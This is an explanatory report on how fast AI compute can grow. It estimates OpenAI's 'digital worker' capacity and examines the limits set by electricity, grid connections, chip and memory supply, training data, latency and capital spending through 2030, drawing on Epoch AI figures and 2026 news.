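Tokens per day are a poor measure of how much useful work an assistant does. Using data up to September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Each digital worker would do as much in a day as a person, but only on tasks that AI can already do.

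The estimate starts with the number of tokens OpenAI produced. Epoch put the company's inference hardware at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, enough for about 1e25 FLOP a day at realistic utilisation. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the hardware could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage data gave a similar figure of 20 trillion, based on about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for business customers. Epoch's median estimate was 19 trillion.

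The number of human workers these 19 trillion tokens equal depends on how many tokens it takes to do a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, the tokens equal 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may achieve less than a token of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. A working day would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two approaches to get 7 million. Dividing OpenAI's compute by a common estimate of the human brain's compute gives only about 100,000.

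Altman made a comparable calculation on a podcast in December 2025 and called his numbers "horribly rough". MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation* quotes him as guessing that an AI company generates about 10 trillion tokens a day and that 8 billion people produce 20,000 each, or 160 trillion in total. By these guesses, one company generates about 6 percent as many tokens as humanity. With short prompts, the Blackwell chips of 2025 could generate about 1,700 trillion tokens a day, roughly ten times his estimate for humanity, although token counts are a poor measure of what people or models achieve.

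An older method estimates how many copies of a model its developer could run after training on the chips that trained it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied it to GPT-4. He assumed that training took 3e25 FLOP over 115 days, a rate of 3e18 FLOP/s. At 1e12 FLOP per token, the same chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. This is probably an overestimate, because utilisation is usually lower in inference than in training.

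Estimates of how many AI systems could run when AI first matches human professionals range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. One disagreement is over whose chips to count. A company with an AI that could do any remote job would earn enough per chip to outbid nearly everyone else for cloud capacity, so the relevant total might be most of the world's compute. But other customers hold long contracts, buyers need time to adopt the system, and a government might confine it to secure sites. The number of systems could therefore start near what the developer's own chips can run and grow over months or years.

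It is also uncertain how much computation an AI system would need to do a person's job. The first system to succeed may need to reason at great length. If it used a thousand tokens for each token's worth of a human professional's thinking, the same chips would support a thousandth as many AI workers. Developers would have a strong reason to reduce the number of tokens needed, so the number of AI workers could rise quickly even without new hardware.

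Seven million workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but a small addition to a global workforce of billions. They could have a larger effect if OpenAI concentrated them on AI research, since the leading laboratories together employ only about 10,000 people. They would also be cheaper than people for work they could do. Epoch estimates that an hour's worth of debugging costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with a programmer, although Ord's figures suggest that this advantage shrinks or disappears on tasks near the limit of a model's ability.

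OpenAI alone would need almost 1,200 times its 2025 inference capacity to run one such worker for every person on Earth. If that capacity grew 3.4x a year, getting there would take just under six years, or three to eight years across Epoch's range.

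## Can enough electricity, chips and data be supplied?

There will probably be enough electricity, chips and data for the largest training run. In August 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about 4x a year until 2030, and judged that a run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Supplying the whole industry is harder. If total compute keeps growing at its present rate, by the end of 2029 it will need about three times as much electricity as AI would use in 2030 under one well-known projection.

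If training compute grows 4x a year from Grok 4, the largest known run, it will reach 2e29 FLOP in November 2029.

Epoch AI estimated how large a run each input would allow by 2030:

| Input | Available for one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 1e29 to 5e30 |
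| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The ranges are 80 percent intervals. For chips and for power across several sites, they cover only what one developer could use for a single training run, after subtracting what competitors and users would use.

### Why the run would need 6 gigawatts

Epoch starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling raise that to 1,700 watts:

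16,000 × 1,700 watts ≈ 27 megawatts

A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected three savings by 2030. Chips do 1.28 times as much arithmetic per watt each year, or about 4 times as much after six years. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles the arithmetic again. Runs that last three times as long spread the work over more days. The power needed is then:

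27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

Epoch rounds this to 6 gigawatts. The saving it expects from better chips looks realistic so far. By its current figures, a GB200 does about 1.75 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as an H100, which equals a little over two years of progress at 1.28x a year. Epoch also assumed that nobody would train at 4 bits, but researchers have since done so in experiments, so the requirement could turn out lower. However, the estimate assumes a run three times as long as Llama's, which would take seven months. A laboratory that wanted to finish in Llama's 72 days would need about 17 gigawatts.

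Six gigawatts is just over 1% of the 477 gigawatts that the United States generated on average in 2023, but it is a lot for one place to draw. An aluminium smelter, one of the most power-hungry kinds of factory, draws about one gigawatt.

### One site or several?

Epoch based its range for a single site on company plans and on what utilities thought possible. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, although two other utilities wanted to cap it at 300. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering a campus of up to 5 gigawatts. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that 1-gigawatt sites existed but a 5-gigawatt site would be hard to find.

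The largest sites have now reached the bottom of that range. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. Cooling and other overheads add at least a fifth to each figure. Epoch infers many of the figures from cooling equipment in satellite images, and expects about 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

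Colossus 2 has the most computing power, about 1.5 million H100e according to Epoch AI. At 8 bits and 40 percent utilisation, it could do the following in six months:

1.5 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 1.9e28 FLOP

That is almost 40 times the estimate for Grok 4 and already within Epoch's single-site range for 2030. A run of 2e29 would need about eleven such sites, or one site running for more than five years.

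The largest planned sites are bigger, but none comes close to 6 gigawatts:

| Site | Planned power for computing | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 megawatts | 2028 |
| Anthropic and Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,925 megawatts | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 megawatts | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 megawatts | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 megawatts | 2027 |

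According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. Known plans imply slower growth. Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips (H100e) in January 2028. That is 2.5 times Colossus 2's computing power and comes 14 months later, which works out to growth of about 2.2x a year. Epoch lists a planned site only once construction has started, so others may still appear. When Epoch launched its data-centre database, it estimated that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100e, which Hyperion alone could supply.

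Larger runs will probably have to combine several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Each site works on its own share of a batch of training text, and the sites then exchange their corrections to the model. On an 11,000-kilometre loop of cable, long enough to link the main American data-centre regions, each exchange would take at least 0.11 seconds. About 240 million exchanges would fit in a 300-day run, enough for 6e31 FLOP of training if each batch has 60 million tokens.

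Moving the data takes longer than waiting for the signal to travel between sites. With one large network switch at each site, exchanging corrections for a model of 16 trillion parameters would take about 5 seconds and limit the run to 3e28 FLOP. Epoch expected developers to install many switches in parallel, which would raise the limit to between 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP. Extra cable costs little compared with the chips it connects.

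To estimate the power available across several sites, Epoch projected the capacity of all American data centres and subtracted what other uses would need. About 40 gigawatts growing 15 percent a year becomes 90 by 2030. Other uses take 60, which leaves 30 for AI. The largest company might hold a third of that and put 80 percent of its share into one run:

30 gigawatts × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 gigawatts

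The projected growth in capacity from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 in 2030 now looks too cautious. It implies about 9.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, but the 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database already have 20.4, including cooling. Some of these are outside the United States, but the database misses many smaller American sites. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and had been tripling its capacity every year. At that rate it would pass 6 gigawatts in early 2027, though it would need much of that for users and experiments.

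### Waiting for the grid

Data centres need transmission lines as well as power plants. In 2024, Epoch found that new American transmission lines took about ten years to complete, new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers could take two years to arrive. Utilities had built little during decades of flat demand. Gramlich, an analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), said the industry had "got out of practice on building new infrastructure".

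These delays persist. pv magazine USA's *Interconnection queues cut across new renewable and fossil source timelines* (2026) describes a study by the consultancy Enverus, which finds that builders can finish data centres much faster than they can get power for them. Utilities have started to favour plants that can supply power reliably and soon over those that applied first.

Official forecasts of electricity demand have risen sharply. Fortune reports that NERC, which monitors the reliability of the North American grid, expects peak summer demand to grow by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years, 69 percent more than the growth it projected a year earlier. Forecasters in Texas expect the state's annual demand to more than double between 2025 and 2035, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

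Requests for grid connections overstate real demand. TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* reports that American data-centre developers have asked for 1,066 gigawatts, or 83 percent of the country's large-scale generating capacity. Many developers submit the same project to several utilities to see which can supply it first. Others are speculators who hope to sell a site with a connection. When Exelon, a utility group, began to require financial guarantees, the data-centre demand it considered highly probable fell from 18 gigawatts to 11.

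The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to about 28 percent of the requests, or around 300 gigawatts. The 12 percent with firm commitments comes to almost 130 gigawatts. But even committed power may not arrive soon. PJM, the largest American grid operator, pays generators in advance to be available at times of peak demand. At its auction in summer 2026, it fell 6.8 gigawatts short of its reliability target. That shortfall is a little more than the power the whole 2e29 run would need.

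The economist Severin Borenstein accepts that the queues are inflated but thinks the shortage is real. He argues that utilities can't meet near-term demand because the equipment for new capacity isn't available on the scale required (Broadband Breakfast, *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated*, 2026).

### Texas pauses its approvals

Political decisions can quickly stop data centres from connecting to the grid. In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted data centre connections to the state's main grid pending an audit of every data centre that wanted to join. The grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), was considering requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of them from data centres. The grid's record demand, set that July, was 91 gigawatts (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

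On the day of the order, ERCOT stopped approving power for new data centres of 75 megawatts or more and suspended its first joint study of large projects. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that a separate halt to state environmental permits began in September and ended by mid-November. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT's pause had ended. Its reports were due on 10 December.

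The audit may help serious developers by shortening the queue. In September, ERCOT provisionally placed 66 gigawatts of projects in its top tier and 128 in a second tier, and excluded 302 gigawatts from the study. But for now, the pause delays even well-funded projects that need a new approval. Texas has several of the largest planned sites, including one in Abilene for Microsoft that Epoch expects to reach 1.5 million H100e in November 2027.

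Opposition has also grown in Virginia. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, at the centre of Northern Virginia's data-centre hub, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Epoch based its range for single sites partly on this hub, the largest in America, where it expected capacity to grow from 5 gigawatts to about 10 by 2030.

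Rising electricity bills give residents a reason to object to data centres. An independent monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from PJM's last four capacity auctions to data centres (Broadband Breakfast, *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand*, 2026). Borenstein estimates that the surge in demand has raised retail electricity prices in the PJM region by 10 to 20 percent.

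The federal government has not overridden local rules. In June 2026, its energy regulator opened six proceedings on how data centres connect and who pays, including terms for customers that can cut their demand on request. But *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) reports that developers now face rules that vary more than ever by location. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity will come online.

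### Can developers generate their own power?

A developer can avoid much of the queue by building a gas plant next to its data centre. The Texas order may not apply to sites that run entirely on their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

Power plants cost much less than the chips they supply, so money is not the main obstacle to supplying enough electricity. Epoch estimated in 2024 that a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture, while H100 chips cost about $17,000 per kilowatt of power they use. Building the plant and running it for nine months would add at most 20 percent to the cost of the chips. Epoch expected this to reach 40 percent by 2030 because newer chips use more power per dollar spent on them.

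How quickly on-site power can be built is less certain. Builders can complete a gas or solar plant in under two years, not counting permits, and the United States added 250 gigawatts of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010, an average of 25 gigawatts a year. But an on-site plant still needs turbines, transformers, skilled workers and usually a new pipeline. On-site power therefore helps most when developers lack only a grid connection, and much less when they all want the same equipment.

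### From wafer to finished chip

Making an AI chip takes three scarce inputs: processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, makes the dies by printing circuits onto silicon discs called wafers and cutting them into rectangles. One wafer yields about 28 usable H100 dies. Memory companies, led by SK Hynix of South Korea, make HBM by stacking memory chips on top of each other. TSMC then joins the die and the memory on a shared base, using its version of advanced packaging, called CoWoS.

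In 2024 packaging and memory limited the production of AI chips. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity that year, from about 14,500 wafers a month to 34,000, and planned to increase it by 60 percent a year through 2026. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was nearly sold out until 2026. Memory companies increased production partly by converting lines that made ordinary computer memory, which leaves less memory for other computers and phones and can continue only until they run out of lines to convert. Wafers were plentiful by comparison, since 2 million H100s needed only about 5 percent of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip.

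Epoch expected the number of AI dies to grow 30 to 100 percent a year and each new chip to be 44 percent faster than the last year's. It projected that factories would produce 10 to 37 million leading-edge wafers in total by 2030, with about a fifth going to AI chips. A middle value gives:

20 million wafers × 0.20 × 28 ≈ 110 million dies

If the average chip is four times as fast as an H100, the chips would be equivalent to about 450 million H100s. A developer that used 26 percent of that capacity for one training run would have close to Epoch's median estimate of 100 million H100 equivalents, which is enough for 9e29 FLOP.

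Sales have kept up with this forecast. Computing power sold per quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. If chips became 44 percent faster each year, the number sold grew about 70 percent a year, in the upper half of Epoch's range. Limited supplies of packaging and memory may still have kept sales below demand.

The 2e29 FLOP training run needs the equivalent of 16 to 20 million H100 chips. Epoch assumed that one laboratory could get about a fifth of the world's chips, so the world would need the equivalent of about 100 million H100s. Chipmakers had probably sold about 42 million by the end of September 2026, and at the current growth rate total sales would pass 100 million about a year later.

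Wafers may soon be scarcer than they were in 2024. If sales grow 2.5x in 2026, they will total about 33 million H100e. Suppose that all of these were GB200s, which are worth 2.53 H100e and contain two large dies each:

33 million ÷ 2.53 × 2 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.9 million wafers

TSMC's leading-edge capacity was about 2.2 million wafers a year in early 2024. If the number of wafers used for AI grew 70 percent a year, it would reach about 2.7 million in 2028, more than all of that capacity. Epoch expected leading-edge production to grow only 5 to 20 percent a year. AI companies could outbid makers of phones and laptops for a while, as Apple did when it took about 90 percent of TSMC's newest production in 2023. After that, growth would depend on new factories or more computing power from each wafer. The GB200 increases computing power per wafer by less than it increases speed per chip, because much of its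 extra speed comes from a second die.

### Export controls and China

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls mainly affect who gets the chips, since TSMC can sell its output elsewhere. They have little effect on whether an American company could do the 2e29 run, but they greatly affect whether a Chinese one could.

Electricity is a much smaller problem in China. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured the country's AI centres and reported that people there considered energy supply a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). Chinese companies added more than a terawatt of generating capacity in a decade, but they owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

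The largest sites show the same gap. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has a capacity of about 105,000 H100e, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei reached about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, but Parekh reports that new American limits restrict this too.

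### Is there enough data?

At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2e29 FLOP would use 820 trillion tokens to train a model with about 41 trillion parameters. Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates, which is enough for a run of 8e28 FLOP at the same ratio. If training compute grows 4x a year, developers would run out of new web text around 2029.

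Images and video could add about as much again. Epoch counted roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online and valued each image or second at 22 tokens, for a total of 440 trillion. This is the weakest part of the estimate, because an image could be worth anywhere from 2 to 290 tokens. It is also unclear how much a model learns about reasoning from video. The top of Epoch's range, 20 quadrillion tokens, assumes high values throughout and a model trained on all the data ten times.

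Developers may run short of data sooner with mixture-of-experts models, because they often train them on far more text per active parameter. Reflection's Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, 500 trillion tokens would support a training run of only 1.5e27 FLOP, three times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Developers could respond by making more parameters active, but the model would then cost more to run.

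Synthetic data, which AI models write themselves, could fill the gap at a cost in compute. Suppose a model with N parameters writes the training text for a new model that will use ten times as much training compute. The new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters. Epoch assumes that the older model can produce good enough text by reasoning at length, which makes each token ten times as expensive to write:

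Writing one token: 10 × 2N = 20N

Training on one token: 6 × 3.2N ≈ 19N

Synthetic text would then double the compute a run needs, which equals about half a year of growth at 4x a year. Epoch left synthetic text out of its range because nobody had shown that it worked for pre-training at this scale. A model trained too heavily on other models' text can also get worse.

Reinforcement learning has since reduced the need for text in a different way, because the model learns from its own attempts. If the 2e29 run were split evenly between pre-training and reinforcement learning, as Grok 4's reportedly was, pre-training would need about 580 trillion tokens instead of 820 trillion. But reinforcement learning needs a supply of tasks with answers that a computer can check. These are easy to produce for programming and mathematics, where software can run a program or verify a proof, but much harder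 for law or management.

A shortage of data would probably make additional compute less useful but not stop compute from growing, since developers can still train larger models on the same text.

### The latency wall

Some delays in training remain however many chips a developer has. A model processes each batch layer by layer, and each batch has to wait for the corrections from the one before. The shortest possible run therefore takes:

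delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

Epoch estimated that each layer of a model involves four matrix multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. On a server with eight GPUs, each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, including the time to exchange results, or at least 110 microseconds per layer. With batches of 60 million tokens, the largest training run possible in nine months is about 6e31 FLOP. Very large models have to spread each multiplication over many servers, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7e30 FLOP.

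Larger batches would raise the limit, but beyond a certain size, adding more data to each batch barely improves what the model learns from it. Epoch's range of 3e30 to 1e32 assumes that the useful batch size grows with the model. Even the low end of that range is 15 times larger than the 2e29 run. Newer hardware should also help, since a GB200 rack directly links 72 chips instead of eight.

Reinforcement learning brings a delay that Epoch's calculation leaves out. A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes almost three hours to finish a million-token attempt. If every round of training waited for such attempts to finish, a nine-month run would fit about 2,300 rounds. Developers can overlap the rounds, but the model then learns from attempts by a slightly older version of itself.

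### Which limit comes first?

Epoch expected power to be the first limit on AI compute in the United States, followed by chips. Many others agree about power. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American compute. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that Sam Altman answered "Electrons" when asked what would do most to make more compute available. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the country has enough electricity but has trouble getting it to data centres. If so, more power lines and faster approvals would help more than new power stations.

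The world's AI chips together strain the power supply far more than any single training run. If their total computing power grows 2.5x a year and arithmetic per watt improves 1.28x a year, their electricity use almost doubles every year. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 need about 22 gigawatts at the average efficiency of OpenAI's fleet. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring this to about 300 gigawatts.

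*Scaling Intelligence*, a 2025 report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, projected about 100 gigawatts for AI worldwide in 2030, according to Gillett. About 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States. At that share, American data centres would need around 200 gigawatts more within four years, nearly as much as NERC expects total North American demand to grow in ten years. Growth in total compute will therefore probably fall well below 2.5x a year before 2030, unless chips become more efficient much faster than they have so far. The wafer estimate suggests that chip supply will tighten at about the same time, so extra power alone wouldn't restore the trend for long.

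Some analysts think the demand won't materialise. Lovins (2025) says that AI's technical efficiency roughly quadruples every year and warns of at least $100 billion in wasted investment. He recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry predicted that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Borenstein likewise notes that computing use grew twentyfold during the internet boom while the electricity it used less than doubled. McKinsey's *Powering AI* concludes instead that a short-term power shortage is more likely than a surplus.

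The evidence since 2024 supports McKinsey's view for the next few years. Efficiency has improved quickly, but people have used the savings to process more tokens, and AI's power use has kept rising. The surplus of rented chips in November 2026 shows that demand could still weaken.

The 2e29 run could go ahead even if a shortage of power slowed the whole industry. If total compute grew only 1.8x a year, the world would have about 210 million H100e at the end of 2029. The run would need about 8 percent of them for six months. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a single company could plausibly supply that many.

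## Can spending and construction keep pace?

Spending on AI chips and data centres is growing about 70 percent a year, enough for the amount of new compute to grow about 2.5x a year. For compute to grow 4x a year, spending would have to nearly triple every year, and no forecast for the industry in 2027 comes close. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, but they can only do that for a few more years.

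### What the largest companies spend

Capital expenditure (capex) by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft totaled over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is also 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024, so the 2024 total was about $250 billion. They probably spent a little over $400 billion in 2025, and they expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026. Their capex would then have grown by an average of about 71 percent a year from 2024 to 2026.

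The money now exceeds what most of these companies take in. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capex. In the table below, free cash flow and Microsoft's quarterly capex come from the Financial Times by way of Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, and the other figures come from Fitzgerald:

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Capex expected for 2026 |
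|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195 to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135 to $145 billion |

Some of this capex is not for AI, since Amazon's total includes its retail business. But other companies also build AI data centres, and Epoch AI expects worldwide AI capex to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is almost 1 percent of world output, or 3 percent of US output.

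None of the four had given a capex figure for 2027 by the end of November, though Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" and Google that its capex would "increase significantly". The broker JM Financial, quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026), projects $935 billion for the four largest cloud companies, a rise of 28 percent. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely, a rise of 37 percent. Bank of America estimates as much as $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

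The highest forecast comes from Colette Kress of Nvidia, which sells the chips. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026) reports that she expects the five largest companies to spend about $1.3 trillion. Even that is only 78 percent above the 2026 total for four companies, and part of the increase comes from counting a fifth. SpaceX plans faster growth, from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

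AI laboratories earn far less than the four cloud companies spend on capex. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI had $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Their combined revenue equals 13 percent of the four companies' capex, up from about 4 percent a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the two laboratories count revenue differently and the cloud companies also earn money from AI in other ways. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year rose from $2.5 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in 2026, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

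Profits come closer to matching the spending, but they no longer cover it. LaC News24 puts the combined third-quarter operating profit of Apple, Broadcom, SpaceX and the four big spenders at $182 billion. The capex of the four big spenders alone was larger than that.

### What fourfold growth would cost

The compute that a given budget buys depends on how fast chips' performance per dollar improves, which Epoch AI puts at 1.49x a year since 2023 and about 1.3x over a longer period. With spending growing 70 percent a year, the faster rate gives:

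1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5x a year

This matches the growth in chip sales that Epoch measures. If compute is to grow 4x a year for long, the amount added each year has to grow 4x as well, and spending must then grow by:

4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7x a year, or 4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1x a year

The gap between 1.7x and 2.7x widens quickly. Starting from $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027, Epoch's round figure, annual spending would be:

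| Year | Growth of 1.7x | Growth of 2.7x | Growth of 3.1x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.9 trillion | $7.3 trillion | $9.6 trillion |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion | $20 trillion | $30 trillion |

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so fourfold growth would take roughly a fifth to a quarter of it by 2030. Epoch concludes that this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even the present growth rate of 70 percent would bring AI capex to more than 4 percent of world output.

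Many forecasters expect much less. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank cites forecasts that America's biggest technology companies will spend a total of about $5.5 trillion on capex by 2030. If these are the same four companies and the count starts in 2026 or 2027, their spending would grow only 21 to 27 percent a year. New compute would then grow about 1.8x to 1.9x a year if chips keep improving at the recent rate.

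AI compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Suppose chipmakers sell 33 million H100e in 2026, bringing the world total to 53 million, and spending then stays flat. Better chips would still raise sales to about 49 million in 2027 and 73 million in 2028. The world total would grow 1.9x in 2027 and 1.7x in 2028.

### A larger share of the same chips

Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, and their compute was growing faster than the world total. A lab that rents its chips can do this by outbidding other customers, even if no one builds more than already planned.

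Epoch illustrates how long this can last. Suppose the two laboratories start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share grows by a third each year:

20% → 27% → 36% → 47% → 63% → 84%

The laboratories pass 80 percent of existing compute just before the end of the fifth year. Less than a year later they would need more compute than exists, so their growth has to fall to the industry's rate. From then on, they could sustain fourfold growth only if the whole industry's spending nearly tripled every year.

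In practice, the limit may arrive sooner. Epoch's later estimates imply that the two laboratories' combined fleet grew 4.9x in 2025, from about 0.6 million H100e to 2.9 million. At that rate, they would reach 80 percent of the world total in about three years if the total tripled each year. Google, Meta and SpaceX are also competing for chips. The five leading laboratories together already had about 38 percent of running compute, assuming that chips take three months to install. If they grew a third faster than the total, they would reach 80 percent in 2.6 years. Owners who use chips for advertising or search also have little reason to give them all up.

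OpenAI and Anthropic are still expanding quickly for now. Epoch cites outside forecasts that each will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs in the second quarter were four times those of a year earlier. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its capacity would grow 2.5x a year from 2025, somewhat slower than before.

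### Longer projects and earlier commitments

Money isn't the only thing that could slow the build-out. In an essay on lead times, the delays between planning a project and using the result, Epoch AI argues that larger investments run into slower kinds of construction:

| What a laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
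| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase adds about a year. Epoch expects investors to fund one expansion, see what the resulting models earn and then decide on the next, because nobody wants to pay for a thousandfold increase and then discover that the products don't sell. If each step takes longer, investors get the evidence later and growth slows.

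Longer construction times also make overestimating demand more expensive. Suppose a company builds for demand that triples every year, but demand only doubles. If the project takes two years, the company will have built for nine times the original demand when actual demand is only four times the original, so 56 percent of its capacity will have no customers. If the project takes five years, it will have built for 243 times the original demand when actual demand is 32 times, leaving 87 percent unused.

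Epoch applied this to OpenAI when the company had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. Epoch estimated that lengthening lead times would delay this to about 2035. The 2035 estimate depends heavily on how the delays accumulate as compute grows. Adding just one year for each tenfold increase would postpone the date by less than two years, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two such increases. Epoch also says the effect could be considerably smaller than its best guess.

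Construction has since been faster than the essay suggested. Epoch now finds that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years, near the short end of its range for very large sites. It expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to be finished in 2028, rather than in late 2029 or 2030 as the essay projected. OpenAI also plans to triple its spending in 2026, which is faster than the essay's trend of 2.2x a year.

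Buyers have also committed money before seeing the returns. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases and similar obligations, together more than five times its expected capex for the year. Anthropic's contracts for computing capacity total $630 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company can't cancel 70 percent of that, so it has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

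The slowest stage in Epoch's table, building new chip factories, is still ahead, however. A gigawatt site needs a building, power and chips from existing factories. If AI outgrows those factories around 2028, as the wafer estimates suggest it could, chipmakers will have to decide on new ones four or five years before they know the demand. Smaller delays have already affected spending plans. Microsoft cut its 2026 capital spending forecast by $5 billion because outside companies delivered capacity late.

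### Boom or bubble?

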